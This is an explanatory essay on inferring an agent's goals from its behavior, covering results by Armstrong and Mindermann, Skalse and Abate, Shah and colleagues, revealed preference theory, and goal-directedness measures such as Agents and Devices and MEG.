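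Suppose two environments have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities for some state-action pairs. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any table of expected rewards for the second environment, some reward function is equivalent to the true one in the first environment and matches the table in the second for all of those pairs. An observer who has watched the system only in the first environment, and who allows rewards to depend on the state where each step ends, therefore can't guarantee anything about what the inferred reward will favor where the transition probabilities have changed.

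## Inferring goals and irrationality together

So far the observer has known how the system turns a reward into behavior, either perfectly or with noise of a known form. People fit neither description, because many of their mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student plans well would infer that the student wanted to lose sleep and be late, while one who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take would infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who knows neither the student's goals nor the student's biases has to infer both from the same behavior, which is impossible without further assumptions.

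### Any reward fits any policy

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a system's reasoning, including any errors, as a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A rational planner returns an optimal policy for any reward. A planner that plans perfectly but mixes up left and right returns LLL for a reward in cell 3, where a rational planner would return RRR. A planner and a reward are compatible with an observed policy if the planner returns that policy for that reward. LLL is therefore compatible with both a rational planner and a reward in cell 1, and a planner that mixes up left and right and a reward in cell 3.

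Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the complete policy, so further observation can't help. By their Theorem 1, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. To prove this, they choose the planner that returns that policy whatever reward it receives.

Suppose the reward is 1 in one of the three cells, and a planner may assign any of the eight deterministic policies to each of these three possible rewards. There are then 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 planners. For each reward, 64 of them return LLL (some do so for more than one reward). So if the observer considers all planners equally likely, seeing LLL doesn't change the probability of any of the three rewards.

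Observing a system in more environments doesn't necessarily help either. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching an optimal system under every possible set of transition probabilities would determine its reward up to harmless changes. But an irrational system may go wrong in a different way in each environment.

Someone who acts on a system's behalf without knowing its reward can do badly. A policy's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible total. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy the helper might choose, some reward makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. To see why, take the reward R with the widest gap between the totals of the best and worst policies. The distance of the helper's policy from the top of that gap is its regret under R, and its distance from the bottom is its regret under −R, which reverses the ranking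 of policies. The two distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one is half of it or more. In the corridor, with rewards between −1 and 1 for each move, the widest gap is 20, so for any policy the helper chooses, some reward gives a regret of at least 10.

### Five accounts of always going left

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that are compatible with any deterministic policy and explain nothing about it. They call such pairs degenerate. The table gives these three for LLL, along with the pair most people would guess and the same pair with both signs reversed.

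| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: returns the best policy | 1 in cell 1 | It wants to be in cell 1 and goes there |
| Indifferent: returns LLL for any reward | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing and goes left anyway |
| Greedy: takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move left, 0 for each move right | It wants to go left for its own sake |
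| Anti-greedy: takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move left, 0 for each move right | It dislikes going left and always does it |
| Anti-rational: returns the worst policy | −1 in cell 1 | It wants to avoid cell 1 and always goes there |

The greedy planner's reward is the earlier reward for obeying a rule. All five pairs predict the same behavior in every cell, but what a helper should do depends on which pair it uses. With the rational planner's pair, it should take the system to cell 1. With the anti-rational planner's, it should keep the system out of cell 1, and with the indifferent planner's, it can do nothing for the system.

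### Does simplicity favor the right pair?

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a given computer language, that outputs a description of an object. They then list six basic operations that a program can perform:

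- attach the zero reward to a planner
- attach the greedy planner to a reward
- apply a planner to its reward, which gives a policy
- reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward
- turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it
- turn a policy into the reward for obeying it

Chains of these operations convert any compatible pair into a degenerate one. For instance, a program can apply the planner to its reward, turn the resulting policy into an indifferent planner, and attach the zero reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these conversions, and the reversal of signs, each lengthen the shortest description of any pair by at most c bits.

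Proposition 7 follows because, in a c-reasonable language, converting the simplest pair compatible with the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs adds at most c bits. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 500, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,500. By Proposition 8, reversing both signs of any compatible pair gives another compatible pair whose complexity differs by at most c.

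Both propositions are proved for c-reasonable languages, and ordinary programming languages very likely qualify with a modest c. Finding the move with the highest immediate reward, for example, takes only a loop and a comparison. But one can design a language in which a single 0 encodes the right pair and every other pair needs an enormously long program. There is no settled definition of a reasonable language, a problem Leike and Hutter also met when they tried to exclude dogmatic priors.

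The propositions place the degenerate pairs near the minimum but don't locate the intended pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's goals and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's Conjecture 9 is that the intended pair for a human is well above the minimum, and they support it with qualitative arguments. One is that human biases take a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product. Another is that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently, and people's judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that an account of someone's biases contains information about whoever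 wrote the account, which the behavior doesn't supply. They add that thinkers have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple way to derive goals from behavior.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, since it runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favors the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favors the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but a mixture can still pass, such as one that handles half of all situations with a fixed rule and the other half with a reward for obedience.

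None of these measures excludes the intended pair with both signs reversed. The reversed pair's planner and reward are each as complex as the intended ones, and it takes almost exactly as long to run. It also predicts the same behavior in every new environment, because minimizing −R is the same as maximizing R.

### The case for Occam's razor

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions, which also allow degenerate pairs, such as an empty void and a law that every event then happens exactly as it did. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics. Kokotajlo also pointed out that everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove is consistent with what he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs would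 then be slightly longer, because the shortest way to write them would be to write the intended pair and convert it.

Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the system. It is false for LLL in the corridor, because "go left" is shorter than any program that plans. But suppose a system takes the shortest route to one particular cell from anywhere in a maze with a million cells. Given a map, a table of its moves would have a million entries, while a route-finding program and the number of the goal cell would be very short. The shortest description of this policy is probably a rational planner with a reward at the goal. A small difference in length could then be decisive, since a simplicity prior usually halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, and 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely.

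Humans could be like the maze runner, only with a more complicated planner. Kokotajlo argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasons for Conjecture 9 don't show otherwise. The intended pair may be very complex, but so is human behavior, and only the difference in complexity matters. The pair may also contain information that the behavior lacks and still be the shortest way to write the behavior down, just as the laws of physics also cover events that never happened. Armstrong answered that the intended pair has to generate an extra object, a measure of how biased the person is in each situation, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive this from behavior. Kokotajlo thought this assumed what it was meant to show. I think he is right that Conjecture 9 remains open. Even so, he guessed that Occam's razor is insufficient, partly because the simplest account of a human brain probably has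 many parts, and people would have to debate which of them an AI should serve and which it should try to surpass.

The physics comparison is weakest for the pair with reversed signs. A physicist can reverse a sign throughout a theory without changing its predictions, because the laws and initial conditions stay together. An AI meant to help someone separates the reward from the inferred planner and maximizes it, so if the sign is wrong, the AI will do the worst thing possible. Even if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the protection against this is the few bits that a double negation adds to the description, and whether it adds any depends on whether the language treats rewards or losses as the default.

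### What else the observer has to assume

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had raised a similar difficulty in 2015 with what he called the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable representation of roughly what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of everything that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considered even this simplified problem wide open.

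Christiano's explanation starts from what the inferred goals are for. To perform as well as an expert, an AI can imitate the expert, and a more accurate model of the expert is always better. To perform better than the expert, it needs to know which parts of the expert's behavior are mistakes, and even a perfect model of the expert would just reproduce them. So the model of error is "the main affair", and Christiano doubted that it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behavior. He made an exception for narrow domains such as driving, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is enough. This exception has held up. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes a survey that reports great success in using inferred rewards to guide self-driving vehicles in new environments. Christiano's argument isn't a proof, and it doesn't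 count against using IRL for imitation, but it explains why success in driving may not carry over to running a company or designing a city.

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which can't be deduced from observation. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a later post by Armstrong, suggests that an AI with a good grasp of human concepts might need only a simple reference to these assumptions. In another post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong ascribes preferences in order to satisfy them, unlike the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance ascribes beliefs and goals to something in order to predict it.

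One such assumption is about whether people choose rationally when they are manipulated. Suppose a person buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. If the planner is rational in every situation, the person wanted the product, but if it is rational except under manipulation, the purchase is no evidence of what they wanted. Both accounts fit everything the person does. People's testimony doesn't settle such questions, because what they say is part of their behavior, and trusting it is another normative assumption.

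This remedy seems unavoidable to me, but it has drawbacks. Assuming that a system is close to optimal for some reward rules out no behavior, for the reasons given earlier, so no behavior can show that the assumption was wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann also give evidence that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, and even with the order of questions, which makes it harder to say whose assumptions an AI should adopt.

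### Learning a bias from data

Rohin Shah and his coauthors tested whether an algorithm could learn a planner from examples if it had some help. The simulated demonstrators moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were optimal. Others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged the risk of slipping, or gave in to nearby temptations. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve types in all.

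The planner was a neural network. One algorithm first learned how the demonstrator behaved on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. Another was given no rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers scored each inferred reward by the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would collect if it followed the inferred one. The table also shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves after the walls had moved. High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good.

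| Method | True reward collected, average of 12 demonstrators | True reward collected, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behavior | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational behavior | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 86% | 89% | 64% |
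| Learned planner, no such start | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planner built for optimal behavior | 72% | 98% | 26% |

The method that had neither known rewards nor a near-optimal start predicted behavior best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. This degenerate solution occurred in practice and held up when tested in new environments. The exact planner recovered the optimal demonstrator's reward almost perfectly but predicted the demonstrator's moves badly.

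Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the bias improved results less than the network's approximations worsened them. Their figures support this for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner averaged 96 percent and the planner learned from known rewards averaged 87. But for the six noisy ones, the exact planner averaged 48 percent and the learned planner 92. Assuming that a noisy system is optimal therefore did much more harm than approximating. The learner also had an advantage that it wouldn't have with people, because each demonstrator planned the same way on every grid.

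Later work has looked at biases of a known form. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, gives an example in which a bias helps the observer infer rewards. Two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, revealing nothing about them. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk. According to Skalse and Abate, the same study found that a wrong model of behavior can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

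### When the model of rationality is slightly wrong

Researchers know the standard models of people are wrong because they can detect differences between human data and data the models generate. It matters how much a small modeling error distorts the inferred goals.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes in the observer's model are harmless. Suppose the observer assumes that the system follows a model f, which turns rewards into policies as a planner does, when it really follows g. With true reward R*, the system produces the policy g(R*), and the observer infers some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The mistake is harmless if R′ is always equivalent to R*, for instance if both rank all policies in the same order. Provided that the observer would infer an equivalent reward if f were right, Skalse and Abate prove that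 the mistake is harmless exactly when the system behaves as f implies for an equivalent reward, that is, when g(R) = f(t(R)), where t replaces each reward with an equivalent one.

Misjudging the amount of noise is harmless in this sense. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a soft-optimal policy depends only on the reward divided by the noise level. A system with twice the assumed noise therefore looks like one with half the reward, and halving every reward does not change the ranking of policies.

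By contrast, a small error in the discount factor can lead the observer to infer a reward that produces different behavior. The soft-optimal system from earlier goes left three times out of four in every cell, with a noise level of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the observer believes the discount factor is 0.89. Cao and colleagues' formula lets the observer choose any value for each cell. If the observer chooses 1,000 for cell 3 and 0 for the others, the inferred reward for going right from cell 2 is about −891, and staying in cell 3 earns about 109 per step. With a discount factor of 0.89, this reward fits the behavior perfectly. But a planner that uses the same reward with the correct discount factor of 0.9 goes to cell 3 and stays there, although the system prefers to go left.

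The discount factor is wrong by only 0.01, but that error multiplies a value that the behavior does not determine. Removing the part that amounts to potential shaping leaves an extra reward of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for each arrival in cell 3. An error in the probabilities of moving between cells works the same way. In this example, the error in the reward nearly cancels out if the planner that uses the reward has the same wrong discount factor.

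Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of such errors in general. They reject the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards because it can be large when the lists differ only in scale, which doesn't change what is best. It can also be small when both lists contain very small rewards, even if they rank all policies in opposite orders. Their measure first removes differences in shaping, redistribution and scale. By this measure, they find that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function." This result concerns the rewards that the data permit, and a particular algorithm's error depends on which of them it selects.

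Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so a wrong model of this kind can fit the data perfectly and give the observer no warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward is then still well defined, though it need not be the agent's own. More data can also make an observer certain of something false. In an experiment in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm had to identify a simulated investor's attitude to risk from a list that didn't include the true one. It became practically certain of a candidate close to the true one. The mistake may therefore have been mild, but the algorithm's confidence was not evidence of that.

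### When the observer has the code

Developers can copy an AI system, reset it and run it in any situation they can construct. This is a great practical advantage over studying people, but the theorem still applies, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the complete policy. Access to the system's code does provide information beyond the policy. In an appendix, they imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet when only one hand he could have would beat hers. She may want the money, and run a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and run a program that estimates her chance from his behavior and calls if it is below one half. In that case, she has judged from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Either program would explain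 the call, and an observer could tell which one she is running by reading the code.

This works only if the variable that looks like a chance of winning really represents one. A programmer's labels make that plausible, but a trained neural network has no labels, so the observer must first find out what its internal quantities represent. In a navigation program with a separate route finder and a list of destinations, the observer can identify the planner and the reward directly, but a trained network may not have two such parts.

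Knowing how a system was trained also gives only limited help in inferring its goals. A training process takes a reward function and produces a policy, so it is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The developers therefore know for certain that the training process and the training reward are a compatible pair, and they can test this by changing the reward and training again. But, as with the circling boat, that pair describes how the behavior came about, not what the system pursues. The known rewards that helped Shah and colleagues' algorithm were the ones their demonstrators actually planned for, so the training reward can't take their place. Training also can't distinguish a system that maximizes R from one that minimizes −R, since both behave identically and receive the same rewards.

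Developers usually need to know which of these descriptions is right less than a helper does, because they want to predict and control the system more than to satisfy it. Degenerate pairs predict the current policy as well as any other pair. The choice of pair matters when one part changes and the other doesn't, for example when a system gets more time to plan. Suppose the corridor system follows LRR, staying at either wall and going right from cell 2. It may be looking only one step ahead, with rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1 in cells 1, 2 and 3. Or it may be planning far ahead with rewards of 0.95, 0 and 1, so that walking from cell 1 to cell 3 isn't worth the delay. If the developers make the system look exactly three steps ahead, it will leave cell 1 in the first case and stay there in the second.

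## Scoring an ascribed objective by what it excludes and predicts

Two accounts of a system's goals can both fit its behavior but differ in how informative they are. A good account rules out much of what the system might have done and correctly predicts what it does. Economists were among the first to measure this, because they faced the same problem in explaining consumers' purchases.

An economist who records someone's purchases at various prices can always find a utility function that the purchases maximize. A constant function works, because every purchase maximizes it. Economists therefore require that the shopper always prefers more to less, which excludes the constant function and makes it possible to test whether the shopper maximizes utility.

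Suppose a shopper has $4 to spend on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $1 a pound and pears $2, and she buys two pounds of pears. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she buys two pounds of apples. On Monday she could have bought two pounds of apples and had $2 left for more fruit. If she prefers more fruit to less, she must value two pounds of pears above two pounds of apples. Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite by the same reasoning, so no utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both days.

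A shopper reveals a preference for what she buys over anything else she could have afforded that day. These preferences form a circle if, for example, she reveals a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some continuous utility function that increases with every good fits her purchases if and only if her preferences never form a circle in which at least one rejected alternative cost strictly less than what she bought instead.

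Passing this test may still mean little. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed checking how often random choices would fail it. Suppose the shopper spends all her money each day, and every split of it between apples and pears is equally likely. She fails only if she buys more than 4/3 pounds of pears on Monday and more than 4/3 pounds of apples on Tuesday. Each of these has a probability of 1/3, so she fails one time in nine, and the test would rarely catch a shopper with no preferences. If she has $10 on Tuesday, she can't fail, because any purchase that uses up the $10 would have cost at least $5 on Monday, when she had only $4.

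### Hit rate minus area

Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, studied a score that combines both considerations. For a theory that predicts a set of outcomes, the score is the hit rate (the share of observations that fall in the set) minus the area (the share of all possible outcomes that the set contains). Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, applied the score to a panel of Spanish consumers. They asked whether passing a revealed preference test is a success for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes", and found that using the score can radically change how well the theory appears to perform.

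In the corridor, an outcome is one of the eight policies, and the hit rate is 1 if the observed policy fits the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives the scores of four claims, first for a system that follows LLL and then for one that follows LRL.

| Claim | Policies allowed | Score if the system follows LLL | Score if it follows LRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is optimal for some reward | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
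| It is optimal for some reward on cells | 6 of 8 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| It is optimal for a single goal cell | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| It is optimal for a goal in cell 1 | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | −0.125 |

A system that picked one of the eight policies at random would fit each claim with probability equal to the claim's area, so every claim would score 0 on average. A claim with a smaller area gains more when it is right and loses less when it is wrong. The scores also depend on what the observer can see. If the system always starts in cell 2, the goal-cell claim allows all four possible paths and scores 0, while the claim that the goal is in cell 1 allows one of the four and scores 0.75.

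The score can be too high for a claim that an observer makes up after seeing the behavior. A reward of 1 for every move to the left also allows only LLL, so it scores 0.875, the same as a goal in cell 1. But an observer who constructed this reward after seeing LLL would have constructed a different one after seeing RLR. That observer is really claiming only that the system is optimal for some reward, which excludes no behavior and so scores 0. To score a claim fairly, we need to know what the observer would have claimed if the system had behaved differently.

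### Goals that shorten the description

One way to penalize this freedom is to count how much information it takes to specify an objective. Any of the eight corridor policies can be specified with three bits, one bit for each cell. A reward for matching the policy has to record the rewarded move in each cell, which also takes three bits. The description must also include a program that finds the best policy for a given reward. This makes it longer than the policy itself, so the reward explains nothing.

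Naming a real destination can make the description much shorter, as it did for the maze runner. If the maze has 10,000 junctions with two choices at each, listing the system's choices takes 10,000 bits. Given a map, naming the goal takes 14 bits and a route-finding program might take 1,000, so describing the choices by their goal saves nearly 9,000 bits.

Few behaviors can pass a test of this kind. In a language where no description is the beginning of another, at most 2ⁿ⁻ˢ descriptions have n − s bits or fewer. So at most one in 2ˢ of the 2ⁿ possible policies has a description that saves s bits. For example, at most one policy in 1,024 has a description that saves ten bits. This holds even if the observer chooses the goal after seeing the behavior, as long as the language was fixed beforehand.

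*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah's essay about the twitching robot, calls a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior treats it as maximizing expected utility. By this definition, the robot is not goal-directed. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the whole world and picks whatever maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of the twitching, and it predicts the robot just as well. The choice of programming language can change the lengths of the programs, but only by at most a fixed number of bits.

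The essay also allows a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to someone if they can predict it most easily by treating it that way. Anyone can predict a chess program better by asking what they would do to win than by working through its code on paper. Shah objected that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that they have goals, and that this is no reason to fear laptops. His example counts only against the looser version, since the shortest program for predicting a laptop doesn't depend on who is using it.

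Another commenter pointed out that applying the test to a proposed AI design requires working out how the design would behave and comparing that behavior with what various maximizers would do. Anyone who can do this could probably find out directly whether the system would deceive people. The test is therefore more useful for describing existing systems than for predicting what a new design will do.

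Armstrong and Mindermann's result that degenerate pairs are always among the simplest accounts of a policy doesn't contradict this. In the maze, the indifferent pair is nearly as short as the real explanation only because it still contains the route finder. Without the route finder, describing the fixed habit takes 10,000 bits. A large saving in description length is therefore good evidence that the behavior is organized around a destination, but not that the system wants to get there, because the pair with both signs reversed saves just as much.

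### Agents and devices

The comparison can separate goals from mechanisms only if the mechanical descriptions exclude route finders. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) made such a comparison with Bayes's formula in *Agents and Devices*. They define a device as a rule that maps what the system has seen and done so far to its next action, and an agent as a system that pursues a goal, usually taking the best action but sometimes slipping. An observer gives the device and agent descriptions a prior probability of one half each, then updates on the behavior.

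Three of Dennett's examples compare describing a system by its goal with describing it by its mechanism. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than the goal of reaching the ground, which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, but its goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words.

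Suppose a device in the corridor is equally likely to follow any of the eight policies, and an agent is equally likely to have its goal in any of the three cells, choosing at random if two policies serve the goal equally well. A device then follows LLL with probability 1/8 and an agent with probability 1/3. If devices and agents are equally likely to begin with, a system that follows LLL has a 73 percent probability of being an agent. For RLL the probability is 57 percent, because an agent with a goal in cell 2 is equally likely to follow RRL. For LLR it is zero, because no goal cell makes LLR optimal.

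Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a grid with walls and four colored balloons. An agent could have any of the balloons as its goal. A device responded only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 possible situations and, with four possible moves in each, about 280 trillion possible rules. The table shows how badly each description predicted six paths that the researchers laid out by hand. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the description assigned to the path, measured in nats, so a lower score means a better prediction. If two descriptions differ by one nat, the one with the lower score gave the path about 2.7 times the probability.

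| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

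The inefficient trip to the balloon gives odds of about 100,000 to 1 in favor of an agent, while the direct trip gives about 900 to 1. In the inefficient trip, the balloon was hard to reach, and the longer path contains more moves that we wouldn't expect from a simple reaction.

These verdicts depend on which agents and devices the observer considers. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only if agents may switch goals. If agents must keep one goal, the path's agent score is 92.1, and it is clearly classified as a device's. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might describe the system that turns at walls as wanting to avoid them, but wall avoidance was not among the four goals.

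A restricted list of devices also avoids the problem with degenerate pairs. Suppose instead that devices include every program a computer can run, and that each extra bit halves a program's prior probability. Any agent can then be written as a device by adding an interpreter, a program that works out what the agent would do. However long the observer watches, the odds in favor of an agent can't exceed 2 to the power of the interpreter's length in bits. Orseau and colleagues considered penalizing devices for computing time too, which would make a device that contains a planner less probable. But they don't penalize agents for planning time, and any device can also be written as an agent, so everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of an agent's goal twice.

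### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. To compute this measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), they start with a utility function U and work out what a system pursuing U would do. Since the system may be more or less competent, they consider every level of expected utility it could reach, and for each level they take the most random policy that reaches it. This assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does.

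In an MDP, these policies are the soft-optimal ones for U. Each has its own value of β, which is 1/λ in the earlier notation. Here β can also be negative, and a large negative β makes the system do nearly as badly as possible. The score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(d) − ln(1/k) ) ]

where the sum runs over the system's decisions, d is the action it takes, k is the number of actions it could have taken, and the average E is over the situations that π leads to. The term ln(1/k) is the score of a random guess.

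In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse heads for it 80 percent of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A soft-optimal mouse then goes the right way with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which is 0.8 if β = ln 2. Among soft-optimal policies, this one predicts the mouse best, with an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, because a soft-optimal policy with an unlimited β predicts it perfectly.

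If β can vary, the units of utility don't matter. With β fixed at 1, the mouse that always finds the cheese would seem more devoted to it if we set the cheese's utility to 2 instead of 1, because the average log probability of its moves would rise from −0.13 to −0.018. With β free, halving it cancels the change. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is 0 for random behavior and at most ln k per decision, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal one. The score is 0 for any goal the system can't affect. It grows with the number of decisions because it measures the total evidence that the system isn't acting at random.

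Multiplying the utility by −1 doesn't change the score either. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19 for wanting it. In the corridor, a system that makes one move, left from cell 2, scores 0.69 both for a goal in cell 1 and for a goal in cell 3. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because they are measuring how unlikely it is that a performance is accidental, and a mouse that runs from the cheese every time is unlikely to be doing so by accident. They add that one could give the score a negative sign whenever a system does worse than random. That correction is needed when the score is used to find out which goal a system is pursuing.

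### Why an unrestricted search finds a goal in everything

Often the observer doesn't know which utility function to test. MEG can then take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions, but that score is uninformative if the class includes rewards built from the behavior itself.

The earlier reward gives 1 for every action that matches a chosen deterministic policy, which can be any such policy. Matching is therefore always worth exactly 1 more than any other action, so with k actions in each state, a soft-optimal system matches with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). In the corridor, where k = 2, this is 99.3 percent for β = 5, and the score is 0.686 per move. As β increases, the probability approaches 1 and the score approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the highest possible. LLL, LRL and the twitching robot can all score arbitrarily close to the maximum this way.

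A policy that involves chance is soft-optimal at β = 1 for the earlier reward, the logarithm of each action's probability. No other prediction could do better on average, so the score is ln k minus the policy's entropy. The corridor system that goes left three times out of four scores 0.13 per move. With an unrestricted class, MEG therefore measures only how predictable a system is.

MacDermott and colleagues point this out and avoid it by letting the utility depend only on chosen variables, such as the system's position, and not on its actions. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little, because the text is a record of its actions. The score may also be misleadingly low if a system pursues something the observer didn't think to include. They therefore interpret MEG as the evidence provided by a particular set of variables,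 so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

Restricting utility to cells doesn't bring back all the exclusions we found earlier, because the score covers only the situations the system reaches. No cell reward except a constant one makes LRL optimal from every cell. But a system that starts in cell 2 and follows LRL only moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3. Rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5 for cells 1, 2 and 3 make that the only optimal behavior, so LRL gets the maximum score.

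MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, while a cliff runs along the top row and wind sometimes blows the agent toward it. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for the cliff, and −1 for every other square. They measured MEG for this reward and also searched for the best-scoring utility function with a neural network that took only the agent's position as input.

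They first made the agent less and less reliable. As the share of time it acted at random rose from a tenth to nine-tenths, the score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to nearly 0, and the best score that the network found fell from 26.1 to 0.09. Even when the agent was mostly pursuing the actual reward, that reward scored far below the network's 26.1. This is probably because a soft-optimal system rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas this agent was as likely to act at random at the cliff's edge as anywhere else. An agent can therefore score low because its errors are unlikely under the model.

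MacDermott and colleagues then extended the goal from one square to two, three and four, with an optimal agent each time. The scores for the actual reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Their explanation for the decline is that doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies do well, although the last score rises slightly. The network's scores stayed between 32 and 35 because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicted this better than the actual reward did. With a single goal square, the network scored 34.3, below the 37.8 for the actual reward, so its search probably missed the best utility function.

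### Goals out of reach, goals in detail, and other agents

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise several objections to measures like MEG, including one about goals that the system can't reach. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good, so the measure can't distinguish searching for cheese from wandering at random. Nor can it detect the goal of a stone that craves cheese but can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that collects black holes and falls into the same one whichever way it goes.

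MEG gives all three a score of 0, because every policy earns the same utility, which leaves only the most random policy as a model to compare. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score, so every behavior counts as equally directed at the cheese. This is a problem only if the score is supposed to reveal what a system wants. As a measure of evidence, 0 is correct, because nothing a mouse does in a grid without cheese could show whether it wants some. The score does depend heavily on which variables the analyst includes in the utility. In the black hole example, if the utility may also depend on the direction from which the mouse falls in, the mouse's choices affect its utility again and it can score above 0.

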